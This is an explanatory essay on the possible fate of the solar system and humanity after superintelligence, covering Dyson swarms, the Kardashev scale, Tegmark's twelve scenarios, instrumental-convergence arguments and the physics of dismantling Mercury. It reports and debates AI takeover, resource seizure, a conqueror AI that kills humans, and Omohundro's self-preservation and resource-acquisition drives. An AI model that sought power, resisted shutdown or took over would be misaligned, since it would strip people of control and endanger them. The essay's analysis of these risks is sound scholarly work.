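# After superintelligence: the fate of the solar system and of humanity

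## What futures are meant, and where do these pictures come from?

A superintelligence is an artificial system, or a society of such systems, that greatly outperforms the best humans at almost all intellectual work. None exists yet, but physicists, novelists, philosophers and AI researchers have written for decades about what might follow one. They describe machines taking planets apart for material and most of the Sun's light powering computers. Humanity might die out, live on under the machines' care, run as software or still give the orders. All of this is conjecture, but some of it follows from well-tested physics, while other parts depend on guesses about a machine's goals.

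A few terms recur in this literature. An AI is misaligned if its aims differ from those that its makers or humanity would endorse. A takeover happens when AI systems gain decisive power over the world against the will of humans. Either can occur without the other. For example, a misaligned system may be too weak to take over. If people willingly handed power to machines, that would not count as a takeover. A Dyson swarm is a very large number of separate collectors around the Sun that together catch much of its light, and "Dyson sphere" is the general name for such a structure of any shape. An upload is a mind that runs as software copied from a particular brain.

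### The quantities involved

The Sun radiates 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Readers who annotated an online copy of Freeman Dyson's *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physics paper from which Dyson spheres take their name, put the world's energy use in 2013 at 1.8 × 10¹³ watts. Consumption has grown since, and 2 × 10¹³ watts is close enough for this comparison. The Sun's output is then about twenty trillion times what people use, a difference of about 44 doublings. The Earth intercepts only about one two-billionth of that output, which is still nearly ten thousand times what people use.

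The usual yardstick for such comparisons comes from the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who in 1964 sorted civilisations by the energy they command. A Type II civilisation uses the entire output of its star and a Type III that of its galaxy. Wright (2020), an astronomer's review of the work on Dyson spheres, traces the finer version of the scale to Carl Sagan, who in 1973 set Type 1 at 10¹⁶ watts and put a factor of ten billion between one type and the next. With power P in watts, the rating is

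K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

which gives about 0.73 for humanity today and 2.06 for a swarm that catches all the Sun's light. The logarithm is flattering, because at 0.73 humanity still uses only a five-hundredth of what Type 1 requires. Popular accounts often define Type I differently, as the use of all the starlight that reaches the home planet. For the Earth that comes to about 1.1 on Sagan's scale.

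### From Bernal to Dyson

The physical side of these futures is older than the electronic computer. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal complained that even if humanity used all the sunlight reaching the Earth, it would waste nearly everything the Sun gives out. He wanted people to live in orbit, in hollow globes about ten miles across that settlers would build mostly from asteroids and other debris. Each would house perhaps twenty or thirty thousand people. As the globes multiplied, they would eventually compete for sunlight and matter. Later, people would reach the stars and turn them into "efficient heat engines", and Bernal supposed that this kind of organisation could prolong the life of the universe many millions of millions of times.

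Bernal also thought the colonists, who would be scientists with mechanised bodies, might leave Earth to the old kind of human as "a human zoo", managed so well that its inhabitants would not notice they were in one. He gave the whole scheme, or something like it, about an even chance of happening.

Eight years later the philosopher and novelist Olaf Stapledon scaled the idea up to a galaxy. In his novel *Star Maker* (1937), a galactic community surrounds every solar system with a "gauze of light traps", which dims the whole galaxy, and breaks up unsuitable stars for their subatomic energy (quoted in The Nation's *Olaf Stapledon's Cosmology of Peace*). Dyson read Stapledon and credited him freely. Interviewed at 93 for Glass Bead's *The Way of the Pacific*, he said that if the Dyson sphere needed anybody's name, it should be Stapledon's.

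What Dyson added in 1960 was arithmetic, and a reason for astronomers to care. His one-page report in the journal *Science* concerned the search for extraterrestrials who send no radio signals. Industry develops very quickly compared with the life of a star, Dyson reasoned, so any civilisation that astronomers can observe is probably millions of years old and has expanded until matter or energy ran short. In a system like ours those limits would be the mass of Jupiter, 2 × 10²⁷ kilograms, and the full output of the Sun. He then checked whether exploitation on that scale was absurd:

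- At 1% growth a year, population and industry multiply by 10¹² in about 3,000 years.
- To take Jupiter apart and rearrange it would cost about 10³⁷ joules, which the Sun gives out in 800 years.
- Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, comes to two tonnes per square metre. That is a layer two or three metres thick, enough in Dyson's view to live in and to hold the machinery that uses the sunlight.

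Any use of energy leaves waste heat, which the structure must radiate away. A star inside such a structure would disappear from ordinary view, and astronomers would find in its place a dark object about the size of the Earth's orbit, at 200 to 300 kelvin. It would be as bright as the hidden star, but in infrared light of around 10 microns. The Earth's atmosphere is transparent near that wavelength, so telescopes of the time could look for such objects.

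The calculation shows only that the quantities are consistent with each other. Dyson assumed that growth would continue for three thousand years, following Malthus in taking as a working hypothesis that living things expand to the limit of their resources. He expressly declined to predict that any of this would happen in our own solar system.

Readers misunderstood the shape almost at once. Dyson had written of a "shell" and an "artificial biosphere", and within a couple of weeks a popular science weekly was calling it a "hollow ball", according to Robert Bradbury's mailing-list post *Re: Dyson shell redux* (2001). Correspondents wrote to *Science* to object. In his reply, which Wright quotes, Dyson agreed that a solid shell or ring would be "mechanically impossible" and said he had meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects traveling on independent orbits around the star". The solid sphere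 in *Star Trek* descends from the misreading.

### Did Dyson mean it as a joke?

Many accounts of the Dyson sphere say that Dyson was only joking. *The Dyson Sphere Search* (Centauri Dreams, 2022) cites an interview, which it dates to 2008, where he called the sphere "a little joke". Ten years later he repeated the remark and added that the whole thing was rubbish, in an interview that Farber forwarded to a mailing list (*Time to Speak About the Gods??*, 2018).

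In that same answer, though, Dyson called the infrared search "a serious proposal". He dismissed as rubbish only the big round ball that readers had imagined from his word "biosphere", by which he meant a habitat of any form. He had spoken more favourably of the idea in 1998, in Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*, where he complained about the name and the rigid shell but concluded that "the idea was a good one". His conduct in the 1960s fits this reading. He defended the proposal in print within months, and in 1966 he published a much longer paper. According to Wright's summary, it argued that no physical barrier prevents building very large, light structures in space or dismantling planets to make them.

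The common claim is therefore wrong about the proposal but roughly right about the ball. There is little evidence that Dyson also meant a plan for humanity. When Nadis (2020) asked him in 2019, for *Freeman Dyson on Human Space Settlement*, whether people should work towards a Type II civilisation, he said he preferred "the diversity of lots of little expeditions". Writers who treat a swarm around our own Sun as the natural next step for an advanced intelligence are drawing a conclusion that Dyson did not draw. Astronomers still use the idea as he intended. In their review, *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) list stellar megastructures among the possible signs of alien technology, but warn that the catalogue mixes mature proposals with speculative ones.

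### Machines enter the story

In Bernal, Stapledon and Dyson, the builders are living beings, however altered. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good instead imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Most later worries about takeover are about whether that condition would hold.

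Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was less worried about humans losing control. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected robots to succeed humans and thought of them as humanity's offspring. He also added uploading to the list of possible human fates, as a way for people to join the robots. A robot surgeon would read a brain layer by layer while a computer took over the work of each layer, until the mind ran entirely on the machine.

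The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined these ideas in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his best-known example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips gains a decisive advantage over everyone else and uses first the Earth, then ever larger parts of the universe, to make them. The astronomical engineering resembles what earlier writers described, but nobody benefits from it, and people die because they are in the way or because their atoms are useful. Bostrom's argument depends on two separate claims, that a real system would reason this way and that it could do the engineering.

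### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

The physicist Max Tegmark widened the range of outcomes again in *Life 3.0* (2017), which describes twelve futures. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes each in a sentence, and the first two columns below follow that summary. The last two columns group the scenarios by control and by human fate. This grouping is not Tegmark's.

| Scenario | What happens | Who controls the resources | What becomes of people |
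|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences coexist under property rights | Many owners, human and machine | Live on, some as uploads |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society by strict rules, and most people approve | The AI | Kept, mostly content |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads coexist with a guaranteed income and no property | Everybody in common | In charge, some as uploads |
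| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence interferes only to prevent another one | Humans, under an AI veto | Partly in charge; progress stalls |
| Protector god | A hidden, nearly all-powerful AI looks after human happiness | The AI, in secret | Kept, but feel in charge |
| Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and exploit its inventions | Whoever holds the AI | Some are in charge |
| Conquerors | An AI gets rid of humans as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources | The AI | Killed |
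| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who see them as worthy heirs | The AIs | Die out gracefully |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who lament their fate | The AI | Kept, unhappy |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans the relevant research | The state | Live on under surveillance |
| Reversion | Society returns to pre-technological life in the style of the Amish | Humans, on a small scale | In charge of very little |
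| Self-destruction | Humanity kills itself by other means first | Nobody | Killed |

Machines hold the resources outright in five of the twelve scenarios, and the outcomes for humans in those five range from extermination to contentment. What happens to people under AI control therefore depends on the AI's goals for them. Human control doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In the 1984 scenario it means a police state, and in the enslaved god scenario everything depends on who controls the AI. Uploads appear only in the two utopias, where they live alongside ordinary humans. The list includes no future in which everybody is uploaded or in which machines copy people without their consent.

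Conn's summaries don't cover the planets or the Sun. A swarm is compatible with most of the futures that contain a superintelligence. Under property rights, many owners might divide the sunlight, while a conqueror would have all of it. The gatekeeper is the most likely exception, because it holds technology back permanently. To that extent, the fate of the solar system is a separate question from the fate of humanity, though what happens to the solar system may well determine how much room humanity has left.

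The twelve entries are also not equally likely, and they are not meant as forecasts. Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, objected to passively asking what will happen and wanted people to ask what they would like to happen. The survey therefore asked its first 14,866 respondents which future they preferred and who should be in control.

### Why the subject seems practical in 2026

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that humanity's actions over the next year would greatly affect the world it ends up in. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that he feared a loss of control over self-improving systems and rejected a "handover" of society to AI. The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton had recently given Congress "maybe a year" to act, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg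 Casar had introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence. Wang runs a laboratory with superintelligence in its name, so he has a stake in the claim that it is near, and the statistician Will Fithian pointed out that he did not offer to slow down. The cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that superintelligence is coming and saw the danger in the people who control the software. Formal forecasts also vary. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027, and an even chance by 2047, that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task. Full automation of every occupation ought to follow soon afterwards, but the combined answers did not give it an even chance until 2116. AI has advanced a lot since then, and the same researchers might well name earlier years today, but a gap of almost seventy years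 between such similar questions suggests that many of them had no settled date in mind.

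## Why would a superintelligence want more than the Earth?

Dyson expected civilisations to expand because living things multiply, but software doesn't multiply unless somebody designs it to. The usual argument that a superintelligence would expand is instead that more matter and energy would probably help it achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. When writers on this subject say a machine "wants" something, they mean only that it reliably picks actions that lead to that result, whether or not it has feelings.

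### Resources as a means to other ends

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) expected almost all advanced AI systems to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" because they appear unless designers deliberately counteract them. In the accompanying talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot, which has a reason to keep itself running because it can't play chess without power. It also has a reason to gather space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), because having more of these helps with nearly every goal.

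*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) splits the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would still have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. Together, the theses are supposed to allow predictions about a machine whose final goal nobody knows.

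Bostrom thinks that how much an agent can use depends on its technology. People soon run out of uses for extra land or electricity, but with good enough engineering, a superintelligence could turn almost any matter into processors, defences, backup systems or simulated civilisations. Such projects could absorb "far more than one planet's worth of resources". Getting more would also become easier. Once somebody has built a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that makes copies of itself from local material, acquiring each further star system takes almost no extra resources. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the universe to build computers to work out the best use of the planet, and more defences to protect it.

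### A model universe made of regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned this reasoning into mathematics. Their universe consists of n separate regions, each in some state sᵢ. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region, and some actions consume resources or produce them. The agent's utility, a number that measures how much it likes an outcome, is a sum over the regions at the end of the run:

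U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

An agent is indifferent to region i if its utility from the region, Uᵢ, stays the same whatever happens there. The region offers a "cheap lunch" if some series of actions there may need resources at first but eventually returns them and yields new ones. Solar panels are the standard example, since they generate more energy than it takes to make them. If the new resources allow the agent to achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could, every optimal strategy exploits region i. A further theorem shows that an agent that does care about the region still exploits it whenever the gain in utility elsewhere is larger than Δuᵢ, the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states.

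A machine that wants to prove theorems presumably doesn't care what state Mercury is in. But if solar collectors built there would produce more energy than it takes to build them, and more energy means more theorems, the machine's best plan uses Mercury. This is true even if the machine bears no malice and lacks nothing on Earth.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the result with a toy model called the Bit Universe. Each region holds m bits, and the agent prefers ones in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which permanently destroys the bit and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to change a zero to a one. In any region it is indifferent to, the agent burns every bit, or all but one, as long as the other regions together start with at least m zeros. In regions it cares about, it sets bits to one and burns nearly all the rest.

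The proofs are short, and the paper concedes that anyone who already finds Omohundro persuasive will think them trivial. The assumptions do most of the work:

- Regions affect each other only through the agent's stock of resources.
- Utility adds up across regions and counts only the final state, so the agent doesn't mind how it got there.
- The agent always finds the best strategy, which in practice would make it close to omniscient.
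- The agent stands outside the universe on which it acts, and rivals enter only as things whose behaviour it can predict.

In such a model, extra resources can never do harm, but a real machine would have to divert effort and run risks to acquire them, and might make enemies.

### Goals that run out, and agents that avoid risk

The theorem also requires that more resources permit a better result, but for many goals, extra resources soon stop helping. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Taking over the world's resources first would delay the delivery.

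Bostrom replies to this kind of example with an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could check that there are 32, then check again, and acquire more resources for more checks. Each check adds less than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected utility would carry on as long as it had nothing better to do. The reply works only if checking sacrifices nothing the agent values. If its goal included even a mild penalty for effort or disturbance, it would stop early. One could also build a machine that accepts any plan above some threshold of success. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this is safe by itself, because a plan to build a powerful maximiser to do the job would also pass the threshold.

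Expansion can be worthwhile for a superintelligence even if extra energy brings diminishing returns. Suppose an agent values each doubling of its energy supply equally. Going from the sunlight that reaches the Earth to the Sun's whole output is 31 doublings, which is enough to justify expansion if collectors are easy to build. But if the agent's goal has a maximum and is already 99.9999% satisfied, the agent can gain at most a millionth of its maximum utility by expanding, and even a slight chance that expansion will end in disaster outweighs that.

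Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, shows why an agent's attitude to bad outcomes matters. The example has ten possible outcomes and two kinds of power over them. With the first, an agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. With the second, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the others a chance of one in twelve. An "easy to please" agent, which dislikes only one outcome, prefers the first power because it raises the chance of success from 92% to 100%. A "hard to please" agent, which likes only one outcome, prefers the second because it gives a 25% chance of success instead of 11%. No ranking of situations by power predicts both choices. A cautious machine might therefore build Bostrom's defences across the solar system if it thought expansion would prevent bad outcomes, or stay at home if it thought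 expansion would cause them.

Tarsney still finds some truth in the convergence thesis. Near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty, would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility. The thesis predicts a lot if a future machine has a good chance of getting such power, but much less in a world of many comparable powers, where grabbing more is dangerous and closes off other attractive options.

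### Would random desires favour resources?

Gallow's main objection is that a thing can be worth having without being worth pursuing. He would find a billion dollars useful, but he doesn't value it more than the time he would spend getting it. To find out what a superintelligence would pursue, he supposes that we know nothing about its desires and draws them at random, giving each complete way the world could go an independent random value. In a single choice between any two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either.

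Some biases do appear in other choices, and Gallow finds three. The first favours acts that leave less to chance. If an act A leads to each world W with probability P(W), and the random values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then the expected utility of A varies across possible agents with a standard deviation of

σ √(Σ P(W)²)

Even if an agent's desires are set at random, its choices are biased in three ways. The first bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. If the value the agent places on each result varies independently with standard deviation σ, the expected value of an act with only one possible result also has standard deviation σ, while for an act with four equally likely results it is σ/2. When there are at least three acts to choose from, those with a wider spread are more often the best (and more often the worst). The second bias is towards keeping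 one's present desires. The third is towards choices that allow more choices later. An agent that can take today's prize or wait to choose one of nine others will usually wait, since the first prize is the best of the ten only a tenth of the time. None of these is a general bias towards acquiring resources. The third can even favour repeated games of Russian roulette over a safe option that ends the game, because each round the agent survives brings another choice.

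The disagreement stems from different assumptions about what an agent cares about. Gallow's random agent has preferences about every detail of history, and is as likely to dislike a future that contains a Dyson swarm as to like it. The agent in the regional model cares about a few final results and not about where its energy comes from. The regional model seems closer to how people would specify a goal, since people who commission AI systems ask for specific things such as proofs, profits or cures, not for Mercury to be in a particular state. But a system trained on human writing may also pick up preferences about means, which the model leaves out.

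Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that showing power is useful does not show that a machine would seek it to an extreme degree at the expense of everything else it values. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI chatbot, to imagine itself as a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to give everybody tumours to speed up the research. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent would act if it had the means, but it does count against the idea that such systems must take instructions far more literally than a person would.

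Thorstad argues against the claim that machines would disempower humanity, but expansion into space doesn't require that. The scruples that stop people from robbing banks are about harming others. Because nobody lives on asteroids, a machine that would never seize a city might see no objection to using them. Whether its aims would also lead to human deaths depends on how it regards Earth.

### What the energy would be for

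Most writers assume that a superintelligence would spend its energy on computation, and physics sets a price for one part of that. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that to erase one bit of information at temperature T, a computer must give off heat of at least

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing their intermediate results, could in principle do some of their work for less.

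Present chips are very far from this limit. Take a swarm that catches all the Sun's light and turns one-third of it into electricity, about 1.3 × 10²⁶ watts. Let it feed chips that perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at 700 watts, which is about what Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do. Ignoring the power needed for memory, communication and cooling, the swarm runs

1.27 × 10²⁶ W ÷ 700 W ≈ 1.8 × 10²³ chips

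and performs about 1.8 × 10³⁸ operations a second. Each operation uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, enough to erase some 240 million bits at Landauer's minimum. One operation does erase many bits, but nowhere near that many, so better hardware could get far more from the same sunlight. The example also shows why matter counts as well as energy. At only one kilogram per chip, the chips alone would weigh more than twice as much as the Moon.

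How many minds this amounts to depends on how many operations a second it takes to do what a human brain does. If it takes 10¹⁵, each chip runs one mind and the swarm holds 1.8 × 10²³, over twenty trillion for every person now alive. If it takes 10¹⁷, the swarm holds 1.8 × 10²¹. If the chemistry inside each cell matters, the requirement could be many powers of ten higher. These estimates also assume that running the right program produces a mind.

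Robert Bradbury, who traced the misreading of Dyson's shell, had proposed his own design for a computer of this size in the late 1990s. He called it a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian nesting dolls. Nested computing shells surround the star, and each runs on the waste heat of the shell inside it. Heat can do work as long as it has somewhere colder to go, so the shells can use the same energy several times as it moves outward. If we treat sunlight as ordinary heat at 5,800 kelvin, a single shell at 300 kelvin could turn at most 95% of the Sun's output into work. Two shells, at 1,300 and 300 kelvin, could each turn at most about 77% of the same energy into work, for a total of 154%.

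For computers that already run at Landauer's limit, this advantage disappears. Suppose that a shell receives power L at temperature T₁ and radiates it away at a lower temperature T₂. It can extract work of at most L(1 − T₂/T₁). Dividing by the cost of one erasure, kT₂ ln 2, gives the highest number of bits that it can erase each second:

(L / k ln 2) × (1/T₂ − 1/T₁)

In the total number of bits erased by all the shells, the intermediate temperatures cancel, leaving only those of the Sun and the outermost shell. A single ideal shell at the outermost temperature would therefore erase just as many bits. Nesting does help machines whose operations use a fixed amount of energy well above the limit, as today's chips do.

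A colder outer shell helps an ideal computer, but it needs an enormous surface. If a shell of radius r radiates all the Sun's power L outward, its temperature T is given by L = 4πr²σT⁴, where σ is now the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, T is about 394 kelvin. A shell ten times colder would have to be a hundred times farther out and have ten thousand times the area. Some authors suggest that a patient civilisation would instead wait for the universe to cool.

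### Astronomical waste

The same arithmetic extends beyond the Sun. The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. It is finite, because the accelerating expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of range. In 2003 Bostrom, in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated what it costs to delay using even a part of it. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars. Each might power 10⁴² operations a second, roughly five thousand times the result for the H100 swarm. With 10¹⁷ operations a second per brain, the supercluster could run

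10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds

at any one time. If a life lasts a century, every century of delay loses the potential for 10³⁸ lives, which is about 10²⁹ a second. Bostrom also gave a more cautious estimate without any simulated minds. At ten billion ordinary people per star, the loss is still about 10¹⁴ potential lives for each second of delay.

Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, should care far more about safety than speed, even though these figures seem to demand haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction wastes all of it. He estimated that cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. The phrase "astronomical waste" originally referred to the loss from late expansion. According to the online reference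 entry *Astronomical waste*, writers who now use it to support longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously to what we should do today, usually mean the loss from failed or flawed expansion.

The premise that an unlived life is a loss is disputed. Thorstad cites philosophers who deny that creating additional happy people makes the world better, and others who fear that our descendants might suffer. Anyone who holds either view can accept the physics and still feel no need to fill space with minds.

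### Expansion without a misaligned AI

Bostrom addressed *Astronomical Waste* to human beings, and a perfectly obedient superintelligence could carry out the programme on their behalf. Ordinary economic growth could also lead towards a Dyson swarm, even if no single person wanted one. If world energy use grew by 2% a year from its present 2 × 10¹³ watts, it would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in about 460 years and the entire output of the Sun in about 1,540. Well before the first date, waste heat would make it difficult to keep industry on the ground. Energy use need not keep growing, though, and economies can also expand by using energy better.

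Starcloud, a young American firm, is raising money for data centres in orbit, according to Prospect's *Why tech billionaires dream of servers in the sky* (2026). The columnist thinks the real attraction is an escape from regulators, neighbours and workers. If so, companies have a motive for leaving the Earth that doesn't involve superintelligence. States could have a different motive. Bostrom observes that an agent who starts late may find that competitors have already secured everything within reach. Governments that feared this might race for the asteroids even if none had an immediate use for the material.

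### Reasons to stay small

Bostrom lists several reasons why an unopposed superintelligence might choose not to develop some technology, and most of them carry over to expansion. It might have no use for the result, or discount the future so steeply that no long-term project is worthwhile. It might have promised to refrain, or value restraint for its own sake. It might also worry about its own stability, because a distant colony would need enough independence to act without instructions, and that independence could one day make it a rival.

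The speed of light also limits how quickly a large mind can think. A signal takes about a thousand seconds to cross a swarm as wide as the Earth's orbit, and a processor running at a billion cycles a second completes a trillion cycles in that time. A mind spread through the whole swarm would have to wait for signals to travel between its parts, so a system that wanted to think as quickly as possible would do better in a small volume. More territory would mostly allow it to have more minds.

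Humans in charge of such a machine might prefer the planets as they are, and judging by Bostrom's arithmetic, they could take a very long time to decide what to do with them. But restraint only makes a difference if it is nearly universal. If a thousand agents don't expand and one sends out machines that copy themselves, that one will eventually control the solar system unless the others are willing and able to stop it.

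## Can a Dyson swarm be built from the planets?

A structure that catches most of the Sun's light needs a way to avoid falling into the Sun. A rigid shell relies on its own stiffness, a swarm orbits, and a bubble of statites is so light that sunlight holds it up. The choice of design determines how much material the builders need and whether they have to take a planet apart to get it.

### Shell, swarm or bubble

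Dyson rejected the solid shell within months of his first paper, and a short calculation shows why. A thin shell of radius r that doesn't orbit must carry its own weight. If its material has density ρ and the Sun has mass M, the material is under a compressive stress of

ρGM / 2r

Making a solid shell around the Sun thicker would not reduce the stress in it, because its weight would increase in proportion to its strength. An iron shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun would be under a stress of about 3.5 × 10¹² pascals, more than a thousand times what the strongest steels can bear. Spinning the shell would relieve the stress at the equator but not at the poles.

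The shell would also drift. The gravitational pull of a uniform shell on anything inside it cancels out, so if the shell moved off centre, nothing would bring it back, and it would eventually hit the Sun. In *Ground to Dust*, a study of how swarms destroy themselves, the astronomer Lacki (2025) dismisses solid structures of this size for the same two reasons, excessive stress and gravitational instability.

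In an orbiting swarm, each collector circles the Sun like a planet. Its motion keeps it from falling into the Sun, so it needs hardly any structural strength, and builders can add collectors one at a time. But collectors on differently tilted orbits cross each other's paths and sometimes shade each other.

A statite is a collector light enough for the pressure of sunlight to hold it up against the Sun's gravity, so it does not need to orbit. A bubble of statites could stay almost motionless around the Sun. This avoids the problem of collectors crossing each other's orbits, but each square metre must weigh very little.

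### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) set out the best-known plan for building a Dyson swarm in *Eternity in six hours*. They worked out from known physics how people or their machines might build one to power the launch of probes to other galaxies. They chose Mercury for the raw material because it is close to the Sun and, by their figures, about 70% metal.

A sphere with the radius of Mercury's orbit has an area of 4.21 × 10²² square metres. If half of the planet's 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms goes into collectors, the builders can spend

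0.5 × 3.3 × 10²³ kg ÷ 4.21 × 10²² m² = 3.92 kg/m²

That would make a solid iron sheet half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg call this ample, and expect real collectors to use a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a network of stiffer struts.

To separate all of Mercury's material against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, the planet's gravitational binding energy. The Sun gives out that much in about 80 minutes, but at the start nobody has the collectors to catch it. The plan therefore begins small and uses each batch of collectors to power the launch of the next. It rests on five assumptions:

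1. The first power source is one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury itself.
2. Collectors convert a third of the sunlight they catch into power that arrives back at Mercury.
3. A tenth of that power throws material into space, for instance with mass drivers, which are electromagnetic launchers. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and refining, or is lost.
4. It takes five years to turn launched material into working collectors in the right orbits.
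5. Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

In the first cycle, the panels catch 9.1 gigawatts of sunlight, which carries about 9,100 watts per square metre at Mercury's distance. This yields three gigawatts of usable power, of which 0.3 gigawatts run the launchers. A kilogram needs about nine megajoules to escape from Mercury, so the launchers can send up 34 kilograms a second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years. Half of that becomes collectors covering nearly 700 square kilometres.

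A collector therefore takes less than three days to recover the energy used to launch its material. After that, the builders mostly wait for the material to be processed. In Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation, the available power first rises in five-year steps, which smooth out into steady exponential growth. Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass is removed in the last four years.

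Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that the details hardly matter as long as the feedback works. This is roughly true of the energy assumptions. If the launchers were half as efficient, a collector would need about six days instead of three to collect the energy used to make it, which is still far less than the five-year processing time. The processing time matters much more. If it were fifty years, the same arithmetic would give a total of a little over two centuries.

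They also note that good orbits become harder to find as the swarm fills up, and that the surface contains less iron than the core, so the first collectors might have to use other materials. They worry about how to cool the core as the machines dig into it, although they suggest its heat might help power the work. The simulation includes no limit on temperature.

### The heat problem

On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, only a tenth of the energy that reaches Mercury lifts material off the planet. Some of the rest might remain stored in refined metals, but most would become heat, which a planet in a vacuum can lose only by radiating it. The Stefan–Boltzmann law limits how much it can radiate at a given size and temperature, as it does for a shell around the Sun. The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* applies this law to the plan. If the Sun's entire output turned into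 heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away.

Under the plan, the planet never receives quite that much power. The whole job takes ten times the binding energy, or 1.8 × 10³¹ joules. If most of that arrives in the last four years, the average over those years is more than 10²³ watts, and because the power keeps growing, it approaches 10²⁴ watts at the end. To radiate 10²⁴ watts, Mercury's surface would have to glow at about 22,000 kelvin, nearly four times as hot as the surface of the Sun. Tantalum hafnium carbide, which has the highest melting point of any material according to the post, melts at around 4,000 kelvin, so the launchers, refineries and power receivers would all melt long before the surface got that hot.

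So the builders have to limit the temperature and accept a longer schedule. The table shows how long it takes to remove the whole planet at a fixed surface temperature. The third column uses the post's assumption that each joule of lifting produces one joule of heat. The fourth uses Armstrong and Sandberg's split and counts all the energy that doesn't lift anything as heat.

| Surface temperature | Condition of the surface | Time with 1 joule of heat per joule of lifting | Time with 9 joules of heat per joule of lifting |
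|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | Solid | 13,000 years | 120,000 years |
| 1,500 K | Mostly solid | 2,700 years | 24,000 years |
| 2,000 K | Iron and many silicates melt | 840 years | 7,600 years |
| 3,000 K | Much of the planet's material boils | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 4,000 K | The most heat-resistant solids melt | 50 years | 470 years |

At 1,500 kelvin, about the most that ordinary machinery on solid ground could conceivably withstand, the job takes on the order of 20,000 years instead of 31. Every figure in the table is too short because the table treats the surface area as constant. Accounting for the loss of area as the planet shrinks adds two-thirds to each figure, assuming uniform density.

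The objection rules out the 31-year schedule but does much less damage to the general idea. At 1,500 kelvin and with the same energy split, Mercury could still yield about 8 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of material a year. After a century at that rate, collectors of the heavy design would cover only 0.25% of the sphere, but they would supply about 3 × 10²³ watts, roughly 16 billion times what humanity uses now.

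### Ways round the heat

Better efficiency helps, as the table's two columns show, but not enough to meet the original schedule. At 1,500 kelvin, Mercury's surface radiates 2.7 × 10²⁷ joules in four years. So to lift most of the planet in that time, all the machinery on the ground could waste only about 0.15% of the energy it puts into lifting.

Radiators at 1,500 kelvin would need 47,000 times Mercury's surface area to shed 10²⁴ watts. If attached to the planet, they would have to support themselves against its gravity. The post suggests orbital rings, hypothetical bands of material that circle a planet fast enough to hold up a stationary platform. It does not estimate the power needed to keep the rings stable.

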